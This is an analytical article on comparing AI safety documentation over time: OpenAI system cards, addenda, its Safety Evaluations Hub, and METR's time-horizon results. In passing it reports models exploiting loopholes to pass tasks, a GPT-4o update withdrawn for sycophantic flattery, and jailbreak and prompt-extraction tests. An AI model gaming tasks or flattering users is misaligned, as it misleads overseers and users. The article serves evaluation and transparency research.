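# Living evaluation dashboards, addenda and renamed models: comparing AI safety documentation over time

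## Model documentation and what a comparison over time requires

A system card is a developer's report on an AI model's safety tests, risks and safeguards, usually published on the day the model is released. Some companies call theirs a model card, after a 2019 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) treats that proposal as the conceptual baseline for such documents. Developers also revise cards after release, supplement them with shorter documents and post results on web pages that they update. These practices give the public newer information, but they can make it harder to compare one generation of models with the next.

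The developer writes the card, runs most of the tests and decides which results to print. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, follows the usual structure, opening with a list of models and a short account of the training data. Tables then show how often a model avoids content that OpenAI's policies forbid, withstands jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training), gets facts wrong or misreports what it has done. Later chapters apply the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for deciding whether a model's capabilities create a risk of severe harm. Some cards also include outside work. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, on two reasoning models from 2025, has a section on tests by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, although OpenAI wrote the summary of METR's findings.

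Outsiders cannot judge how hard a private test is, so a change in scores between models tells them more than a single score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable responses to difficult prompts about gore fell to 0.703, from 0.867 for GPT-5.3 Instant. Developers can also drop tests from one card to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that future cards will omit two tests until the company has repaired them. The model had done worse on both, and OpenAI suspected that faulty grading explained much of the decline.

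In these cases the developer pointed out the change, but outsiders compare cards partly to find changes that nobody has pointed out. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) logs which dangerous-capability tests companies report, and whether they ran the final round on the version they released. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three spring 2025 reports, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against a common reporting standard and found that each report gave useful details the other two lacked.

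### Cards, addenda and living pages

A card published at release describes the model as it was then. It works as a fixed record if it has a correct date, stays unchanged, and remains available for readers to retrieve and cite. Not every card meets these conditions. OpenAI published the GPT-5.4 Thinking card on March 5, 2026 and updated a chapter on April 24. The web version of the o3 card is dated March 1, 2024, which cannot be right, since the card uses a METR method that first appeared in March 2025.

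An addendum is a shorter document that reports on a changed or related model and refers back to an earlier card for the rest. In the o3 card, for example, OpenAI leaves the description of its image-generation safeguards to an addendum to the GPT-4o card. Some supplements are part of the older document, such as the appendix on GPT-5.4 mini that OpenAI added to the GPT-5.4 Thinking card twelve days after publishing it. Addenda let developers publish results quickly without repeating earlier material. But readers have to consult two or more documents, and they can soundly compare results across them only if the tests behind the older figures have stayed the same.

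A living page is a web page that its publisher updates at the same address after publication. OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub* in May 2025 to share results on an ongoing basis instead of only at launch. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* offers short summaries that compare a new model with earlier ones and refer readers to the full card. A living page can put several models in one chart, but an update may overwrite the previous figures. METR avoids this on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page it updates periodically, by keeping the original 2025 version available alongside the current one.

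### Conditions for a valid comparison

A reader can treat the difference between a score in an old document and one in a new document as a change in the model only if both tests used the same items (prompts or tasks) and the same grader. The grader is the program, often itself a language model, that decides whether a response passes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, says in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that scoring criteria, rubrics and graders should always match.

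The metric has to match as well. METR's main metric is the time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the statistical analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Scoring rules can change the result even more. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 once METR stopped counting successes that the model had obtained by exploiting loopholes.

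Settings include the instructions around the task, the tools available, the amount of reasoning allowed and the computing budget. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. The International Network's guidance is less strict about settings than about grading, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. An evaluator looking for each model's best performance may reasonably vary the settings, but the result then compares two optimized setups.

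Both scores must also come from identified snapshots, the exact versions of the models. METR originally estimated 5.4 minutes for the GPT-4 snapshot labeled 0314 and 8.5 minutes for the one labeled 1106. A table with a single row for "GPT-4" would hide that difference.

Finally, the reader needs an estimate of noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs and any set of prompts is only a sample. In the o3 card, o4-mini failed two of the 30 prompts on extremist propaganda and scored 0.93, while o3 and the older o1 had perfect scores.

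### What the gap between two scores contains

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a benchmark score as a function of the model, the test and its version, the protocol, the computing budget, the grader and the date, plus an error. A shorter version is enough here. Let S(m, t, c) be the average score that model m would get over many runs of test t under settings c, where t covers the items, the grader and the metric. The old document reports model A and the new document reports model B:

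Y₁ = S(A, t₁, c₁) + e₁

Y₂ = S(B, t₂, c₂) + e₂

The terms e₁ and e₂ stand for chance. We can split the gap Y₂ − Y₁ into four parts by subtracting the first line from the second, then adding and subtracting the scores that A would have had under the new conditions. The last column of the table applies the split to an invented example in which the developer changed the test between the two cards. Model A scored 0.90 in the old card, and model B scores 0.95 in the new one. When the developer runs A on the new test, A scores 0.97, so the rise from 0.90 to 0.95 does not show that B is an improvement.

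| Part of the gap | Expression | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the model | S(B, t₂, c₂) − S(A, t₂, c₂) | 0.95 − 0.97 = −0.02 |
| Change in the test | S(A, t₂, c₂) − S(A, t₁, c₂) | 0.97 − 0.90 = +0.07 |
| Change in settings | S(A, t₁, c₂) − S(A, t₁, c₁) | 0 (settings unchanged) |
| Chance | e₂ − e₁ | 0 (set aside for now) |
| Published gap | Y₂ − Y₁ | 0.95 − 0.90 = +0.05 |

The new test raises scores by seven points, and the new model scores two points lower than the old one when both take the same test. Someone who has only the two model cards sees a five-point improvement and cannot work out the other two figures.

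The parts are sometimes harder to separate than the table suggests. In January 2026 METR changed both its tasks and the software that runs them, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives results for o3 in all four combinations. With the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes on the old software and 78 on the new. With the new tasks, it was 116 and 119. Changing the software first lowers the horizon by 16 minutes, and then changing the tasks raises it by 41. Changing the tasks first raises it by 22 minutes, and then changing the software raises it by 3. The total increase is 25 minutes either way. The margins of error on all four figures overlap widely, so some of the difference between the two breakdowns is probably chance.

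Chance matters in the invented example too. If the new test has 300 prompts, A failed 9 and B failed 15. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the change in the model of about −0.05 to +0.01, which includes zero. A paired test can detect smaller differences. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant card uses an exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts that one model passed and the other failed. If B failed the same 9 prompts as A and 6 more, B is the model that failed in all 6 disagreements, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If the two models failed entirely different prompts, the disagreements split 15 to 9, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 31% of the time. The published averages are 0.97 and 0.95 in both cases, so an outsider without the results for each prompt cannot run the test and depends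 on the developer to report it.

The size of a drop in a score is a poor guide to whether the drop is statistically significant. In the GPT-5.5 Instant results, the score for sexual content fell by 0.051 from GPT-5.3 Instant, and OpenAI marked the change as statistically significant. OpenAI did not mark the larger drop of 0.077 in the score for hate.

### Re-run baselines

A baseline is the earlier model's score, which readers compare with the new model's. The 0.97 in the invented example is a re-run baseline, meaning the developer tested the old model again on the current test instead of copying its published score. Because the developer ran A and B on the same test with the same settings, the gap between their scores reflects only the change in the model and chance.

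The method works only if the old snapshot still exists and someone with access to both the model and the test runs it. If the test is private, only the publisher can do this. METR, which relies on developers for access to models, re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier results. It left out some because they were no longer publicly available, and others because they would have needed significant changes to the supporting software or were too far from the frontier to affect the trend. For two of the 14, a GPT-4 snapshot and o1-preview, METR used runs of the new tasks on the old software that it had completed before OpenAI withdrew the models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose 55% when re-estimated, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR attributes the increase mainly to the new tasks and random noise. Anyone who had compared a newer model's 1.1 result with GPT-5's old 138 minutes would have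 credited much of that increase to the newer model.

When the old snapshot is gone, an analyst can try to convert its score by using other models that took both tests. Costa did this for seven models in METR's data. If the new suite had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, the slope of new results against old on a logarithmic scale would be 1, and one correction would work for all models. The estimated slope was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). The models' horizons were further apart on the new suite, so a correction derived from a strong model would be wrong for a weak one. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models tested on both suites, far more than most system cards include.

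OpenAI publishes re-run baselines for earlier models, and its cards repeatedly note that these values come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the values at launch. The comparison shows whether the new model is safer than the version of the old one now in service. If the old model has changed since its own card was published, the comparison does not establish whether the new model is safer than the version described in that card.

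The choice of test items can also bias a re-run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that two earlier models' lower scores on one jailbreak test are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. A test built from the old model's failures will tend to favor its successor, even when all other conditions are the same.

### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's Standard set of disallowed-content tests was saturated by 2025. o3 scored a rounded 1.00 in 11 of 13 categories in its system card, and no lower than 0.98 in the other two. A better model could have scored almost no higher, and a small change would have been hard to tell from noise. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that the set no longer gave a useful signal of incremental change, and that it planned to stop publishing it in favor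 of the harder Production Benchmarks, which draw on real user conversations. METR had the same problem with its expanded task suite, which was already nearly saturated by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

Saturation is a legitimate reason to replace a test, because near-perfect scores do not show whether a model has improved. Still, a saturated test can reveal a collapse, such as a fall from 0.99 to 0.80. Retiring the test removes that check, and it also breaks the series unless the old and new tests overlap for at least one release. The GPT-5 card provides such an overlap by reporting results on both sets for the new models and their predecessors.

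### How a comparison is lost

Sometimes the old number, Y₁ in the notation above, is missing because the publisher overwrote a living page or took a document down and nobody kept a copy. An archived copy would restore it completely.

In other cases the old card is still online, but the test or settings have changed and no one has published the old model's score under the new conditions. OpenAI cautions in the GPT-6 Astra card that readers should generally not treat scores from earlier cards as directly comparable unless they appear in its current table, since policies, graders and datasets change. A re-run baseline would help here, which an archive of old cards can't provide. Version numbers for tests, which the International Network recommends, would at least let readers notice the mismatch.

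Over time, it can also become unclear which model received a score. A product name may cover several snapshots, and a developer may replace one with another without changing the name. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. That summer, in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI compared gpt-5-main's sycophancy with that of "the most recent GPT-4o model", which scored 0.145, and labeled the row "GPT-4o (baseline)". The card gives the score and describes the test, but a later reader can't tell from the label which version of GPT-4o to test again.

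## OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub

On May 14, 2025, OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub, a public web page where visitors could choose a safety test and compare the scores of different OpenAI models. The company promised to update the page but did not commit to a schedule. *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* (Wiggers, 2025) quotes a plan to update the hub with "major model updates", while Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes a looser promise to update it "periodically".

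### Criticism before the launch

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. According to City AM's summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but only days with newer models. One current tester called this reckless.

That month OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. The company told TechCrunch (2025) that it would not publish a separate card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model (one of the most capable available). Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, disagreed, telling TechCrunch that GPT-4.1's improved performance made a safety report more important, since a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk. On the day the hub opened, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended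 the decision in a post quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025). Heidecke wrote that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with the model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence.

Heidecke's argument works best for tests of dangerous capabilities. If o3 cannot carry out a dangerous task, a less capable model probably can't either. The argument is weaker for tests of how a model handles harmful requests, because the results depend on each model's own safety training, and a less capable model may be easier to jailbreak.

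OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it on April 29, according to its *Model Release Notes*, a running list of changes to its models.

Tom's Guide presented the hub as OpenAI's response to claims that the company wasn't taking safety seriously, and noted similar complaints about Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. In its launch text, OpenAI mentioned no criticism and described the hub as part of a company-wide effort to communicate more proactively about safety. The timing fits the explanation in Tom's Guide but doesn't prove it.

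### What the hub measured

An unofficial copy of OpenAI's page, dated May 14, 2025, describes the tests. Several passages match what journalists quoted at the launch. The hub had four groups of tests, all on text.

The disallowed-content tests checked how models respond to requests for material that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful content or illicit advice. An automatic grader scored the responses on two metrics already used in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*. "not_unsafe" is the share of responses that do not break the policy, and "not_overrefuse" is the share of harmless requests that the model fulfills. Readers need both because a model that refused every request would score perfectly on the first but be useless. OpenAI ran the tests on a standard set of prompts and a harder "challenge" set.

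The hub had two jailbreak tests. One used prompts that OpenAI had collected from human red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The other was StrongReject, an academic benchmark of common attacks. Its metric, goodness@0.1, measures a model's safety against only the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques for each prompt. If a model resists 18 of 20 techniques on one harmful request, its average for that request is 0.90, but its goodness@0.1 is 0 because the two techniques that succeeded make up the most effective tenth.

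The hallucination tests, SimpleQA and PersonQA, measured factual errors by models without web access. SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions with short answers, and PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people. OpenAI reported accuracy and a hallucination rate for each, but its definition of accuracy is unclear. It described SimpleQA as measuring accuracy "for attempted answers", yet defined accuracy as whether the model answered the question correctly. If a model attempts 80 of 100 questions and gets 40 right, its accuracy is 0.50 by the description and 0.40 by the definition.

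Instruction hierarchy is OpenAI's name for the order of priority among the messages a model receives. System messages outrank messages from developers, which outrank messages from users. In these tests the messages conflicted, and a model passed if it followed the highest-priority one. In one version, a system message told the model to act as a math tutor without giving away the solution, and the user tried to trick it into revealing the solution. In other versions, the system message told the model to protect a password or a particular phrase.

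### Scores for GPT-4.1

OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT on the day it launched the hub. In the release notes, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini had gone through its standard safety evaluations, and referred readers to the hub for detailed results. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* (2025) reported the seven scores for GPT-4.1 in the table below. eWEEK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) gave the same figures for all but the challenge set and the instruction-hierarchy test.

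| Group | Test | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Standard set | 0.99 |
| Disallowed content | Challenge set | 0.86 |
| Jailbreaks | Human-sourced prompts | 0.96 |
| Jailbreaks | StrongReject | 0.23 |
| Hallucinations | SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.40 |
| Hallucinations | PersonQA, accuracy | 0.63 |
| Instruction hierarchy | System message against user message | 0.71 |

These results were the hub's clearest benefit to the public, since GPT-4.1 had no card in which they could have appeared. They also bear on the dispute over whether it needed one. OpenAI had excused GPT-4.1 from a card because it was less advanced than o3, but VentureBeat noted that it scored below both o3 and GPT-4o mini on StrongReject, which tests resistance to strong jailbreaks.

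The human-sourced prompts came from people who were deliberately attacking a model, so VentureBeat went too far in taking the 0.96 score on them as a sign of robust safety "under typical use". That score doesn't contradict the 0.23 on StrongReject, which counts only the attacks that work best.

For GPT-4.1, the hub included scores from the standard safety tests but no assessment under the Preparedness Framework, which a system card usually contains. OpenAI did not state in the release notes when it ran the tests, so readers could not tell whether it had finished them before developers gained access to the model in April. The scores alone therefore could not answer the Financial Times report, which was about how long testing took.

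### The case for updating results after launch

OpenAI's main argument for the hub was that a system card describes a model only at launch. Models do change afterward, sometimes within days. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, deployed less than a week earlier to improve response length, after its monitoring tools detected an increase in content flags. In January 2026 it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons at some of the levels users can choose. It also lowered the Extended level by mistake and restored it on February 4. The card from GPT-5.2's launch therefore described a model that reasoned under different settings from those in use after the change.

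A page that OpenAI updates only with major releases would miss most short-lived changes to its models. The faulty GPT-4o update lasted four days, and the o4-mini version lasted less than a week. OpenAI found the o4-mini problem by monitoring real use and could act on it without publishing anything. Updated scores are more useful to the public when a changed model stays in service for months, as long as the developer tests it again.

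The hub also put many models in one place. OpenAI chooses which earlier models to include in each card, and the disallowed content results in the GPT-4.5 card cover only GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. A reader comparing GPT-4.5 with o3, which came out later, had to take one score from each card and assume that the tests had not changed. The hub showed both models together. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) mentions models from GPT-4.1 through GPT-4.5.

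Scores shown side by side are not necessarily comparable, however. OpenAI did not say in the launch text whether it had retested the older models for the hub or copied their scores from earlier cards. Only retesting would rule out differences in the tests or graders.

The remaining argument for a shared page is that models saturate older tests. OpenAI wrote that older methods become "outdated or ineffective at showing meaningful differences" as models improve, so it regularly updates its evaluations. GPT-4.1, for example, scored near the maximum on the standard set but not on the challenge set. When a developer introduces a harder test in a new system card, the older cards still contain only the old test. On a shared page, the developer can add harder test results for every model it can still run, and readers get a complete set of results at once.

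This is a good case for testing models repeatedly and publishing the results together, but the developer can do both without deleting earlier results. Suppose a model scores 0.86 in May and 0.80 in August, after an update. If the August score replaces the May one, someone deciding whether to use the model has the right number, but a researcher who first visits the hub in August cannot see that the model got worse.

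OpenAI promised updates in the launch text, but it did not promise to keep earlier versions or a list of changes. It also did not mention downloadable data or identifiers for the exact model snapshots behind the scores. The page had a "last updated" date, so a returning visitor could see that something may have changed, but not which score, test or model.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behavior, keeps dates and models together in a different way. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has a separate report for each release it measures, such as one dated November 18 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, alongside charts that compare models from many developers. The report for a new release does not replace its predecessor's. The tracker had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks by November 2026. Its chart for chemical misuse covers 54 models. Gray Swan writes and runs the tests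 itself, so developers do not choose which results appear. It keeps the test items private to prevent models from being trained on them, so outsiders can't check the scores by repeating the tests.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI described the hub as a subset of its safety evaluations, meant only as a "snapshot", and told readers to consult system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments as well. Engadget pointed out that OpenAI both ran the tests and chose which results to share, so nothing guaranteed that the company would disclose all its concerns. System cards have the same weakness, but they also explain the results and sometimes include outside work, such as METR's tests of o3, whereas the hub contained mostly definitions and scores.

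The GPT-4.5 card covers more tests for disallowed content than the hub, which describes only OpenAI's own standard and challenge sets. The card includes WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, from which OpenAI took the 200 most toxic in each category. It also includes XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). A visitor to the hub therefore had less evidence from real conversations, and no separate result for harmless requests that a model might misread.

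The most surprising omission was sycophancy. OpenAI had withdrawn a GPT-4o update because of it two weeks before the hub's launch, yet none of the hub's four groups of tests measured it. A model could flatter users and endorse bad decisions while still refusing forbidden requests, resisting jailbreaks, getting facts right and following the instruction hierarchy. Even if OpenAI had updated the hub every day, these tests were not designed to detect sycophancy. OpenAI did report sycophancy scores that summer, in the GPT-5 system card.

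### Revisions after the launch

OpenAI seems to have changed the hub's wording without changing its date. When they reported the launch, both Tom's Guide and Investing.com's *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025) called the first group of tests "harmful content". The unofficial copy calls that group "disallowed content" but still carries the launch date. An unannounced edit is more likely than the journalists simplifying the name, because Tom's Guide used "harmful content" as a heading in a list that otherwise follows the page closely. Such an edit would not affect any score, but it suggests that readers could not rely on the "last updated" date to identify a version of the page.

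*OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an undated tutorial on a personal website, describes a larger revision of the hub. The four groups of tests are the same, with some changes inside them. The tutorial lists the Production Benchmarks alongside the standard and challenge sets, notes that many of these benchmarks run over several turns, and describes the standard set as largely saturated. This version is probably from August 2025 or later, since OpenAI explained its move to the Production Benchmarks in the GPT-5 card that month.

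At that point OpenAI still showed the standard set next to its replacement, as it had in the GPT-5 card. The tutorial lists no models or scores, so it doesn't show how many models had results on both sets.

The hallucination tests may have changed less visibly. The tutorial lists the SimpleQA variant as "simpleqa-verified", a name absent from the launch text, but repeats the old description of about 4,000 questions. If OpenAI had switched to a corrected or smaller set of questions, a new accuracy score would not be comparable with GPT-4.1's 0.40 from May.

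OpenAI's release notes contain little information about the hub's history. In the entries from May 2025 through May 2026, OpenAI mentions the hub only once, in the announcement about GPT-4.1 mini. When it released o3-pro on June 10, 2025, less than a month after the hub's launch, it referred readers to the o3 system card for safety details, explaining that o3-pro uses the same underlying model. OpenAI later announced GPT-5 and several updates to its successors in the notes, again without mentioning the hub.

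OpenAI was still directing readers to the hub in October 2025. *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI*, an overview of its safety work published that month, linked to the hub and listed it under transparency, alongside system cards and public reports on enforcement. The same month, OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that compared the August 15 version of GPT-5 Instant with the one launched on October 3. By naming both dates, OpenAI let readers compare the model before and after the change, which a single current score does not allow.

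These documents show that OpenAI changed the hub's tests at least once and was still promoting the page five months after launch. They do not give the date of each update or list the models OpenAI added and dropped. Dated copies in web archives could supply these details if they include the scores as well as the surrounding text.

Outside researchers can also rerun StrongReject and SimpleQA on GPT-4.1 for as long as developers have access to it, because both tests are public. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but announced no change to developers' access at that time. The new scores might not match the hub's, since OpenAI may have used a different grader or different settings.

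### The move to the Deployment Safety site

OpenAI now publishes its system cards and addenda on a separate site called Deployment Safety. The site existed by May 24, 2026, when ConductAtlas (2026), a service that records changes to companies' web pages, saved a version of OpenAI's main safety page that linked to the "deployment safety hub". The documents' dates cannot establish when the site opened, because OpenAI also put older documents there. For example, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated February 25, 2025, almost three months before the Safety Evaluations Hub existed.

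The new site may have opened earlier. The newest card listed on the saved page was for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, although OpenAI had published the GPT-5.4 Thinking card in March. OpenAI may have stopped adding to the list because new cards were going to the new site, which would put the move in February or March. Or it may simply have neglected the list. In September 2026 ConductAtlas recorded another change to the same page, in which OpenAI removed several links to cards and reports and added a "Load more" button.

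OpenAI's new site, *Deployment safety*, has taken over much of the hub's purpose. On its front page, OpenAI promises information on how deployed models perform in evaluations and on the steps the company takes "to improve over time". The status of the Safety Evaluations Hub in late 2026 remains uncertain. OpenAI does not announce in any of the documents described here that the new site replaced the hub or that the hub closed. ConductAtlas displays only the sentences that changed, so the hub's absence from its record does not mean that OpenAI had removed the link.

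The hub was organized by test, and visitors could compare models on each one. The front page of Deployment Safety lists documents and has no table of scores across models. To compare several generations, a reader has to open the cards and rely on the earlier models OpenAI chose to include in each.

In return, readers get documents they can cite. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the three models Sol, Terra and Luna, is available as a PDF dated July 9, 2026. A researcher can save that file and cite it later, even if OpenAI edits the web version. The site can also hold documents on smaller releases of the kind that went without a card in April 2025. In the autumn of 2026, its front page listed eight recent documents, four of which were addenda or updates to earlier cards. OpenAI thus still reports results after launch, but in separate documents that readers must put together.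 To follow GPT-6 Luna through October 2026, for example, they need its original card, an update it shares with GPT-6 Sol, and a further addendum dated October 29.

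## The GPT-5 addenda of autumn 2025

OpenAI published a full system card with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and supplemented it at least three times by mid-November. *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (September 15) covers GPT-5-Codex, a version for programming. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 27) covers an update that changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The four-page *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 12) covers a point release, an update within a generation of models.

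GPT-5 includes a fast model that answers most questions in ChatGPT and a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, that reasons at length first. The fast model has a different name in each document. OpenAI called it gpt-5-main in August. In October, OpenAI compared two versions, gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3, which it relabeled gpt-5-instant-aug15 and gpt-5-instant-oct3 in November. Readers can match the October and November results by the dates in the labels, but OpenAI did not state whether gpt-5-main in the August 7 card was the same snapshot as the August 15 version.

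### What each document covers

The table lists the main groups of tests in the August card and the October and November addenda. It leaves out the August card's chapter on how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from a model's written reasoning, because OpenAI didn't add that chapter until April 24, 2026.

| Test family | August 7 | October 27 | November 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, Standard set | Yes | No | No |
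| Disallowed content, Production Benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mental health and emotional reliance | No | Yes (new) | Yes |
| Jailbreaks (StrongReject) | Four scores per model | Four scores per model | One score per model |
| Harmful requests with images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hallucinations | Several tests | SimpleQA only; refers to August for more | No |
| Sycophancy | Yes | No | No |
| Instruction hierarchy and prompt injection | Yes | No | No |
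| Deception | Yes | No | No |
| Health, languages and bias | Yes | No | No |
| Tests by outside groups | Yes | No | No |
| Preparedness Framework | Full chapter | No | Conclusions only; refers to August |

The addenda omit some results in areas where OpenAI had reported a problem in the August card. In that card, OpenAI said that gpt-5-main had become worse at following the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among messages, and promised a fix. Neither addendum includes instruction hierarchy results, so readers cannot tell from these documents whether the fix worked.

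OpenAI also promised in August to improve gpt-5-main in threatening hate and exploitative sexual content, two categories where it had done significantly worse than GPT-4o. In the October addendum, OpenAI reported that the score for exploitative sexual content rose from 0.785 for the August 15 version to 0.910 for the October 3 version, while the score for threatening hate barely changed, from 0.780 to 0.791. In November OpenAI replaced both categories with broader ones called "sexual" and "hate", which makes it difficult to track either problem after that.

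The November addendum's omission of hallucination results is more serious, because those results had worsened in October. On SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, OpenAI found that the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 for the August 15 version to 0.52 for the October 3 version. If we treat the two sets of about 4,000 answers as independent samples, the 95% interval for the increase is roughly 0.01 to 0.05, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44. The October 3 figures equal OpenAI's August figures for GPT-4o, which suggests that the fast model had lost the small advantage it had on this test at launch. Without November results, readers cannot tell whether GPT-5.1 reversed the decline.

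The November addendum also lacks a sycophancy score. In August, gpt-5-main had scored 0.052 (lower is better). OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as "more conversational" than the earlier chat model, and a change in conversational style is a good reason to repeat the test.

### Preparedness conclusions without scores

In August OpenAI decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as having High capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI explains the decision at length in the system card, which also covers tests on troubleshooting laboratory work, breaking into simulated networks and reproducing AI research. The card contains assessments by outside groups too, including SecureBio on biology and Pattern Labs on cybersecurity.

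The October addendum does not mention the framework, and the November addendum covers it in three sentences. OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.1 as High in biology and chemistry and kept the matching safeguards. For cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, it wrote that tests of near-final checkpoints (versions saved late in training) indicated that the models had no "plausible chance" of reaching the High threshold, but it published no scores.

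The missing scores matter more for cybersecurity and self-improvement, where OpenAI concluded that the models did not need the stricter safeguards, than for biology and chemistry, where it was already applying them. An outsider can't tell how far below the threshold GPT-5.1 was, whether it had moved closer since August, or whether the final models scored the same as the near-final ones.

In the September addendum, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5-Codex outperformed o3 on all the baseline safety tests, but in the accompanying table GPT-5-Codex scored 0.945 on sexual content involving minors and o3 scored 0.957. The difference is small and may be noise, and readers can see it only because OpenAI published the scores. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5-Codex had improved significantly on cybersecurity tests without reaching the High threshold, but gave no figures to support that conclusion.

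OpenAI returned to a fuller format with the next point release, GPT-5.2. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from December 11, has chapters on deception, health, bias and the individual Preparedness tests. This time, OpenAI drew its conclusions about cybersecurity and self-improvement from final checkpoints. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are both point releases, so the size of a version change doesn't indicate how much documentation comes with it.

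### The fall in the StrongReject scores

For its adaptation of StrongReject, OpenAI inserts a known jailbreak into a request from its disallowed-content tests and sends the result to the model. It then checks the response with the same graders it uses for disallowed content. The score (not_unsafe) is the share of responses that pass.

In August and October OpenAI gave each model four scores, one each for prompts about nonviolent crime, violence, abuse and hate, and sexual content. In November it gave each model a single score. For August and October, the table shows the range of the four scores.

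| Model | August 7 | October 27 | November 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | 0.934–0.978 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, August 15 | – | 0.926–0.967 | 0.683 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 3 | – | 0.957–0.981 | 0.850 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | – | 0.976 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.995–0.999 | – | 0.974 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | – | – | 0.967 |

Between the August card and the November addendum, the fast model's reported scores fell from above 0.93 in every category to 0.683. OpenAI did not comment on the change, writing only that GPT-5.1 Instant did better than its predecessor and that GPT-5.1 Thinking was on par with gpt-5-thinking.

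In the October addendum, the August 15 version's scores were within 0.013 of gpt-5-main's in all four categories, so a difference between the two does not explain the large drop, which came between October 27 and November 12. The date on the model's label did not change in that time.

Averaging can't explain the difference either, because any weighted average of the four October scores must lie between 0.926 and 0.967. A metric that counts only the most successful attacks could produce a much lower number, and OpenAI had used one on the Safety Evaluations Hub in May. But OpenAI labeled the November metric not_unsafe, as it had in August and October.

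A stricter grader could explain the lower StrongReject scores, but there is little evidence for one. OpenAI uses the same graders for StrongReject and disallowed content, so stricter grading should also have lowered the August 15 version's disallowed-content scores. Of the nine disallowed-content categories with the same name in October and November, five had higher scores in November and four had lower scores.

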